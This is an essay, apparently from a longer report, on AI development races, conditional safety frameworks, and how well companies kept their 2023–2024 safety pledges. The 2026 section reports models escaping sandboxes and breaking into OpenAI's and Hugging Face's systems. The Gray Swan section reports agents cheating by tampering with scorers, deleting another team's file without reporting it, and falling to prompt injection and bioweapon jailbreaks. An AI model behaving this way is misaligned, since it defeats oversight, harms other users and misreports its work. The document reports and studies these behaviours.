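### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to keep up as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

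A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards the others. With e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

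s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with µ, because precautions cost a team less of its chance of winning when capability mostly decides the race.

The paper's formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 2. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as a capability gain of half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

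| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Going from two teams to six raises the risk in every column. More knowledge of capabilities also raises it, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising, but with six moderately hostile teams, full knowledge is very slightly safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also lower the risk. When µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.7% with six, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats five others.

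The effect of one company's behaviour on another's is clearest when all teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and e = 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, which would give it an average payoff below 0.4. If it lets the leader win, it receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team could do better by overtaking.

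If the second team improves and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2. The leader takes more risk because its rival could overtake it by cutting corners, even though the rival has not yet done so or released anything. A company with a reputation for carelessness may therefore cause others to take more risk before its own model is ready.

These results concern a different kind of openness from the one that helped players in the minimum-effort game, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Those players could see one another's effort, which corresponds to safety, whereas Armstrong and colleagues varied what teams know about capability. A company could reassure rivals by publishing its safeguards but alarm them by revealing how near it is to its next breakthrough, and a detailed test report often reveals both. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy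 makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, several AI companies sell comparable systems at the same time, and a company that finishes a month behind still has a business. That weakens the pressure to cut precautions on any single release. But the race starts again with every new system, which leaves more room for what Armstrong and colleagues describe as a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others.

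### How careless conduct spreads by imitation

Companies also watch which strategies succeed. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled an AI race in *To regulate or not* (2019) and added pledges to the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of working out the best strategy themselves.

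Developers from a larger population compete in pairs over many rounds. Safe developers always take precautions. Unsafe ones never do, and work v times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. There are three possible outcomes:

- If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), safe conduct is best for the group and spreads.
- If p is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), safe conduct is best for the group, but unsafe conduct spreads.
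- If p is below 1 − 1/v, unsafe conduct is best for the group and spreads.

If skipping precautions makes work 50% faster, the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, developers gradually start skipping precautions, which leaves them all worse off.

A simplified calculation that counts only the final prize explains the gap. Two safe developers share the prize and get ½ each. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they work v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets v(1 − p)/2 on average. That is more than ½ when p is below 1 − 1/v. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize, worth v(1 − p) on average, and the safe developer gets nothing. A developer equally likely to meet either type therefore expects ¾ × v(1 − p) from being unsafe and ¼ from being safe, so being safe is the better choice only when p is above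 1 − 1/(3v).

Careful developers die out in the middle range because they lose everything to careless ones. The public would probably want safety over a wider range than the one in the model, since real accidents can hurt other people, while the model's setback hurts the developer.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the conditions under which pledges change the outcome. If developers can agree in pairs to act safely, and accept a sanction for breaking the agreement, the conduct that is best for the group becomes common. Because signing is voluntary, developers whose work poses little risk can continue at full speed, which a rule for everyone would prevent.

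Companies join the joint pledges on frontier AI voluntarily, as developers do in this model, but face no sanction for breaking them. Without a sanction, a developer in the model who signs and then works unsafely would take the whole prize from any partner who kept the promise. The same summary describes later work by Cimpeanu and colleagues in which a few developers have far more connections than the rest. In that setting, individual and group interests conflict much less, and there is much less need for regulation. A few influential companies might therefore set a good example that the others copy, but they could also set a bad one.

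### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

In both models, competition lowers standards without any company announcing a lower one. A company can also make its own rules depend on its rivals' conduct, as a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a "Critical" one introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

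The clause, under the heading "Marginal risk", concerns a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability, if four conditions hold:

1. It has been able to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done.
2. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
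3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026. The company's April 2025 announcement put the clause more bluntly, saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. The conditions make the clause narrower than the line suggests, and the fourth stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

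Another passage allows OpenAI to consider rivals' conduct without rigorous confirmation or a separate public acknowledgement. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are good enough for a release, one factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it. A careless rival could therefore influence a release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause on marginal risk.

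The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own decision to adopt them could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition is broader than OpenAI's because it can apply when rivals fail to adopt similar safeguards, even if nobody releases a dangerous model.

Anthropic has moved some safeguards out of its own promises. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the policy now opens with actions Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.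 For example, developers whose models reach certain capabilities should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists its recommendations for the industry separately from what the company will do regardless of others. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance these recommendations", but it does not commit to follow them alone or unconditionally. According to GovAI, the old policy had made some of them unilateral commitments. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has a chapter for the industry recommendations and separate chapters on Anthropic's own safety roadmap, its risk reports and external review of them. The policy also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

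OpenAI still makes its promise and lists the circumstances that could release it from that promise. Anthropic turned some of its measures into recommendations and no longer promises to carry those out, so outsiders have no trigger to watch for and no breach to point to. But rivals may be worse off relying on a promise that a company would abandon under pressure than knowing from the start that the promise depends on what they do.

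### Does matching a careless rival make sense?

The companies defend such clauses by arguing that a careful company that falls behind has fewer customers, less money for safety research and less influence over standards, while the careless company carries on. In its clause, OpenAI also argues that its strict safeguards prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere with weak safeguards.

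For a pure weakest-link hazard, that argument is correct but incomplete. Someone who can already get help with a pathogen from one company's model gains little when a second company's model offers the same help. But once the second company relaxes its safeguards, safety is harder to restore, because regulators or rivals must reform two companies instead of one.

The argument is much weaker when each company adds its own chance of disaster, as with loss of control. In the earlier example, five companies each have a 1% chance a year and a sixth has a 10% chance, for a total risk of about 14%. If the five relax their safeguards until each has a 5% chance, each still poses half the sixth company's risk, but the total rises to about 30%. Each might have judged its own step tolerable, since one company going from 1% to 5% alone raises the total only to about 18%. OpenAI's second condition could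 prevent this, provided that the company considers how others are likely to act after it relaxes its own safeguards.

OpenAI's clause permits a policy change without requiring one, and it limits that change, so critics overstate its effect when they object that such clauses let the least careful company reset everyone's policy. The objection is more accurate if several companies have such clauses. The first lapse then lets the others relax, and the only fixed limit is that each stays somewhat better than the company that lapsed first. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk also has no counterpart that obliges the company to tighten its safeguards when a rival adopts better ones.

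Companies could in principle discipline a careless rival by threatening to relax their own standards too, but only if the rival would suffer as a result. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that race dynamics drive developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". A company that can shift the harm to the public in this way has little to fear from its rivals' lower standards.

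A company's influence also does little for the public unless the company uses it to make others safer. OpenAI's clause requires it to explain its own change, but doesn't require it to press the careless rival to improve or to restore its own safeguards once the rival has improved. Adding those two duties would make the clause fit the companies' justification better.

### Companies that held back in 2026

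OpenAI repeatedly delayed models on its own in 2026, which shows that competition does not always force leading companies down to the level of the least careful. The first delays followed an incident in July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

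In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, and the company had found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the use it monitored. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports that the company had moved resources towards safety.

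This evidence is more impressive because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed.

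But the delay was short, and chief executive Sam Altman said it would affect later releases and that new models were still due soon. 刘 also reported online commenters' doubts about whether outsiders could tell a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. By 11 September GPT-6 Astra was on the market, and demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

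OpenAI stopped work again that month after another escape from a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running a model safely. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written digest of a report in The Verge, says the halt began on 20 September and covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the top models. OpenAI said it would resume training only with additional safeguards. BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to a Russian business station doubted the pause would give rivals time to catch up and thought publicity might be part of the motive.

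On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The next day Altman told CNBC that OpenAI's pacing "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

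This is the best evidence that a company can keep a standard to its own disadvantage, since OpenAI gave up a planned release. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold back for long, or for the sake of people it will never deal with. Customers had another Astra model to use in the meantime. The July incident had also damaged OpenAI's own systems and another company's, so OpenAI had self-interested reasons to be careful. The race model predicts caution when skipping precautions gains a team little, and a few weeks may be a small part of this race.

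Both OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in September of slowing down more generally. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui, who also described the difficulty of reaching agreement. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the most outspoken advocates of a slowdown. Such statements carry a legal risk, since chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies over them that month.

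The statements did not produce a joint slowdown that September. None of the four layers of the White House accord that the companies signed on the 29th limited the pace of development. Amodei said that day that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Altman later described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would struggle to pace even its own development, let alone reach an agreement among all the frontier developers.

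On 30 November OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at successive capability thresholds before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, reports that OpenAI argued a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what counts as passing.

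OpenAI has also published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It wants to use perplexity with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Companies need a measure like this to apply a common limit. Until they agree on the limit, though, each can use the same figures to judge how close its rivals are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous.

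## How well have the signatories kept their word?

The leading AI companies can show that they did most of what they promised in 2023 and 2024, while several other signatories can show very little. Researchers have compared companies' documents with the text of a pledge, counted how many met a deadline, asked experts to grade the companies, and tested their models. Most of this evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, so a company's score depends on its openness as well as its conduct.

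### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access to the weights. A company earned a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

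Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the text commits companies to "protecting children" without giving any test of whether they have done so.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53%, but the paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section, and the 16 scores it lists average 52.5%. A misprint in Adobe's score would explain most of the mismatch, which doesn't affect any of the conclusions. Several of the paper's averages come out right if Adobe scored 50% instead of the listed 36.7%.

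Companies did especially badly on securing model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. A detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief, so some of this silence may be prudent. But Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three indicators was met publicly by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves much.

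Eight companies scored zero on another commitment, to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the low scores on this commitment, because a company has no reason to hide a reward for reporting flaws, which only works if people know about it.

Early signatories scored much higher than later ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. The first group's extra time is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

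The gap between early and late signatories is almost the same as the gap between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum. Six of the seven early signatories were members, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37%, below the late group's average. The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical guidance, or it may have attracted companies already doing the work. The scoring also favoured members slightly, because companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum.

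### Does the average or the minimum matter?

The same scores support very different verdicts on the pledge, depending on which number one picks.

| Measure | Score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 signatories | 53% | The companies can show that they did about half of what they promised |
| Lowest of all 16 (Apple) | 13% | At least one signatory can show almost nothing |
| Lowest of the six Forum members (Amazon and Meta) | 67% | Every leading developer that signed can show that it did two-thirds |
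| Lowest of the six on securing model weights (Meta) | 0% | At least one leading developer can show no protection against theft |

The average is a poor measure of weakest-link hazards. If OpenAI had earned the five points it missed, the average would have risen by one percentage point, but a thief could still have targeted a less careful company. Apple's score is also a poor measure, because Apple was not a leading developer of frontier models.

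The lowest score among companies with frontier models is the measure that best fits the weakest-link argument. It is higher than the average for the whole group, so the pledge looks more successful on this measure. This is partly because the six companies counted are all members of the Forum, which asks for a strong commitment to safety, so developers that might have scored badly are left out. Among the seven companies that signed first, the minimum falls to Inflection's 37%. xAI has no score because it never signed the 2023 commitments.

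A total score also hides the practices a company neglects. Supporting the education of students and workers earns one point, the same as detecting insider threats, but only detecting insider threats helps prevent the theft of model weights. Meta earned two-thirds of the points overall but none for protecting its weights. Theft was less of a concern for its main models, because it was giving away their weights at the time. But the promise also covered unreleased weights, and the researchers found no public evidence of how Meta guarded those. The lowest score for protecting weights among the leading signatories was therefore zero, though that score reflects only what outsiders could see.

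### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

Compliance with the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is easier to check, because signatories had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of them, from xAI, was still a draft. METR's update that December listed the same twelve companies, and none of the signatories that had missed the deadline had since published a framework. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories.

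| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Published neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%, had therefore fulfilled the only commitment in the pledge with a firm date. The eight failures are harder to excuse because publishing a document takes a large company very little effort.

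Two of the missing frameworks had still not appeared by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, found none from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all updated theirs.

The updated safety frameworks are weaker evidence that companies are keeping their pledge than the first versions were, because companies may have published the updates to comply with the law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

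The published frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the twelve documents for nine elements. Nine of the frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which were central to the Seoul text. Nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development, but only six gave both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Only these six had all nine elements. So although 60% of the signatories published a framework, only 30% published one with all nine.

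### Missed dates and weakened promises

xAI missed two dates. It brought only a draft framework to the February 2025 summit and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version carries the date 20 August 2025, more than three months after that deadline as well. In the meantime, in July, xAI had released Grok 4, its flagship model at the time. The delay therefore mattered more than a late document usually would, because the company had launched a major model before it had finished writing the rules for such launches.

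Google's best-known lapse was its delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests. It released the model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the card until 16 April. Google said the release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

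Google's reading of the text was defensible, since the Seoul commitments set no date for documenting a model. But the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and users face the same risks whether or not a company calls a release experimental. If that label is enough to postpone disclosure, any signatory can delay its own disclosures by calling a release experimental.

Four leading companies have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found this at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had contained conditions for halting both development and release, so the changes affected some of the most complete frameworks and weakened the promise to halt, the firmest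 duty in the Seoul text.

One member of the institute's review panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another reviewer noted that no developer strictly has to apply its rules if competitors do not apply similar ones. The news site Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

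A company that weakens its framework does not necessarily break its pledge. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic announced its change publicly. A strict count of breaches would leave out this change, even though it may have affected safety more than a model card published three weeks late. California's law may add to the pressure to promise less, because a company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with.

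Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow their frameworks than about whether they have published them. OpenAI's delays in 2026 are evidence that it sometimes does, because it held back models that had not met its standards. There are also signs of weak practice:

- OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of a model finished only after staff had been using that model widely for some time. Any danger from that internal use would have come before the outside results.
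- xAI's framework sets thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".
- Google DeepMind's framework does not make clear which body could halt a release without the agreement of the company's executives.

The problems at xAI and Google DeepMind are defects in the rules themselves, which outsiders can find by reading carefully. Checking whether a company quietly ignored a good rule requires access to its records and staff.

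### What do outside experts make of the companies?

The AI Safety Index covers more than the pledges. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. They used public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey responses from five of the companies. The final scores are averages on the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and a score near zero is an F.

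Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. xAI failed with 0.65, as did DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33. xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, and for the first time it did not return the survey.

Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and their average score is 1.45. Mistral, the lowest of the seven, scored less than a quarter of that. The institute graded all but Nvidia of the six companies that later signed the White House accord. Those five average 1.78, and the lowest, xAI, has 0.65. In both groups the lowest score is far below the average, which was not true of Forum members in Wang and colleagues' study. A pledge's lowest score can seem high simply because the weakest companies did not sign it. That probably explains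 the difference, since xAI and Mistral never signed the 2023 commitments and so were not in that study.

The grades partly reflect conduct that no joint pledge required, so they should not be read as a measure of kept promises. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. The experts also chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the experts disagreed. But only a very large disagreement could close the fourfold gap between Anthropic and xAI.

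Some of the evidence behind the grades bears directly on the companies' 2023 commitment to work towards sharing information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information under their 2025 agreement, but it did not say which members had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. It regularly reports on people who misuse its models, but without a written rule it can decide case by case whether to disclose an embarrassing failure.

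### How often do the models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan tests what models do, so it does not have to rely on developers' documents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a job by itself over many steps, and it might cheat, for example, by tampering with the program that scores its work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and keeps the test material private so that developers cannot train their models on it.

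*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, since the error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the best and worst models is too wide to be due to chance.

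A company's safety record is hard to reduce to one number. Google had one of the best scores in Wang and colleagues' study and the third-best in the AI Safety Index, yet it also offers the model that cheated most. Its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less. Anthropic's models differ too, with a cheating rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its successor. When one bad model is enough to cause harm, a company's worst model on the market matters more than its best.

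The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in a web page or document it reads. For misuse, Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon had a 2.9% chance of breaking through the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of breaking through those of Gemini 4 Neon. A determined person can make many attempts, so neither figure is reassuring.

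Gray Swan measures how models behave, not whether companies keep their pledges. No pledge sets a maximum rate of cheating, so xAI broke no commitment by releasing a model that cheated in half of its runs. The results are useful because they show whether companies with good paperwork also have well-behaved models. OpenAI and Anthropic do well on both, xAI does badly on both, and Google's record is mixed. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

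### What can the public record miss?

A company gets no credit for undisclosed compliance when its score is based on public documents. Apple earned four points out of thirty, but it may have done far more without publishing it. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly. The Future of Life Institute has the same difficulty and says it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

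Scores can also overstate how much a company has done. Four of Wang and colleagues' indicators concern marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. The researchers also gave these points to companies whose models don't generate sound or images, which had nothing to mark. A company with a total of 37% earned eleven points, and if its models produced only text, it got four of those points without doing anything.

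The researchers credited positive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, which gave every company the same baseline. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A company's score could therefore be higher or lower than its real compliance.

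Some companies judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Salesforce said its rewards for finding security flaws met the commitment on outside reporting, but it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only when a company did more than report publicly.

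Public scores may also encourage companies to describe what they already do, since that is the easiest way to raise a score. Fuller descriptions would help outsiders but would not make a model any safer. A high score also does not prove that the pledge changed anything, because the early signatories may have been doing much of what it requires before they signed.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each company report, about six months after signing a pledge, what it has done about every promise. Anthropic already has a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions. If every signatory had one, it would be much easier to tell whether a company had fallen behind or just hadn't publicized its work, though readers would still depend on each company's own account.

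Outsiders know least about how well companies secure their model weights, even though this is the area where the least careful company matters most. The Future of Life Institute did not grade companies on their spending to protect weights because they so rarely disclose it. In Wang and colleagues' study, eleven companies scored zero on weight security. All eleven may have had poor security, or several may have had good security that they didn't disclose.

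## Is it better to have every company sign, or only the willing?

A reluctant company can weaken a pledge while it is still being drafted. When every company has to agree on the wording, each can block any duty it dislikes, so the text tends towards what the most reluctant company will accept. The drafters could instead leave reluctant companies out and ask more of the rest, but then the companies that most need to improve would have promised nothing.

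### The least ambitious programme

Diplomats faced this problem long before AI companies did. In 1980 the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about fisheries, proposed what scholars now call the law of the least ambitious programme. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, quote its central claim that collective action "will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

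The law assumes that a measure needs the consent of everyone it will apply to, and that each party weighs only the gains and losses it expects for itself. It also assumes that the parties judge the measure on its own merits, which rules out payments or favours in return for a signature.

Suppose six companies are negotiating how long outside experts should test a model before its release. The longest periods they would accept are eight, six, six, four, two and one weeks. A rule that needs all six signatures can require only one week. Without the most reluctant company, the group can require two weeks, and without the two most reluctant, it can require four.

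In 1998 Underdal added that only a "pivotal" party, one that the agreement cannot do without, has a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force without the United States, which had rejected it. Which AI companies are pivotal depends on the hazard. Hardly any company is indispensable to a pool of shared safety research. But if one badly guarded model is enough to help someone make a pathogen, every company with a capable enough model is pivotal, and the law applies fully.

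Hovi and Sprinz argue that the law holds less often than people claim. Many international bodies vote by majority, although in one database members of environmental bodies decided by unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases. Members can also isolate a laggard. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious party to European negotiations over pollution from large combustion plants. The other countries compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave way. On catalytic converters for small cars, there were too many reluctant countries to isolate, and an ambitious rule became possible only after voting changed from unanimity to majority.

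The order of proposals also matters. Suppose one company wants a strict text and another a weak one, but both prefer either text to none. If they vote on the weak text first, the company that wants the strict one can safely reject it, because the other will then accept the strict text rather than end up with nothing. If they vote on the strict text first, they end up with the weak one for the same reason. Whoever controls the drafts and the agenda can therefore determine how strict the pledge is.

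### Why few join when there is much to gain

Underdal's law concerns what an agreement will require. The economist Scott Barrett studied how many parties will sign an agreement when no outside authority can enforce it. Barrett (1994) found that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a simpler version of the argument, with an example that works as well for companies as for countries.

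Each of five companies can take a precaution that costs it 4 and gives every company, including itself, a benefit of 3. If z companies take the precaution, each of them receives 3z − 4 and each of the others receives 3z.

| Companies taking the precaution | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
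| 5 | 11 | – |

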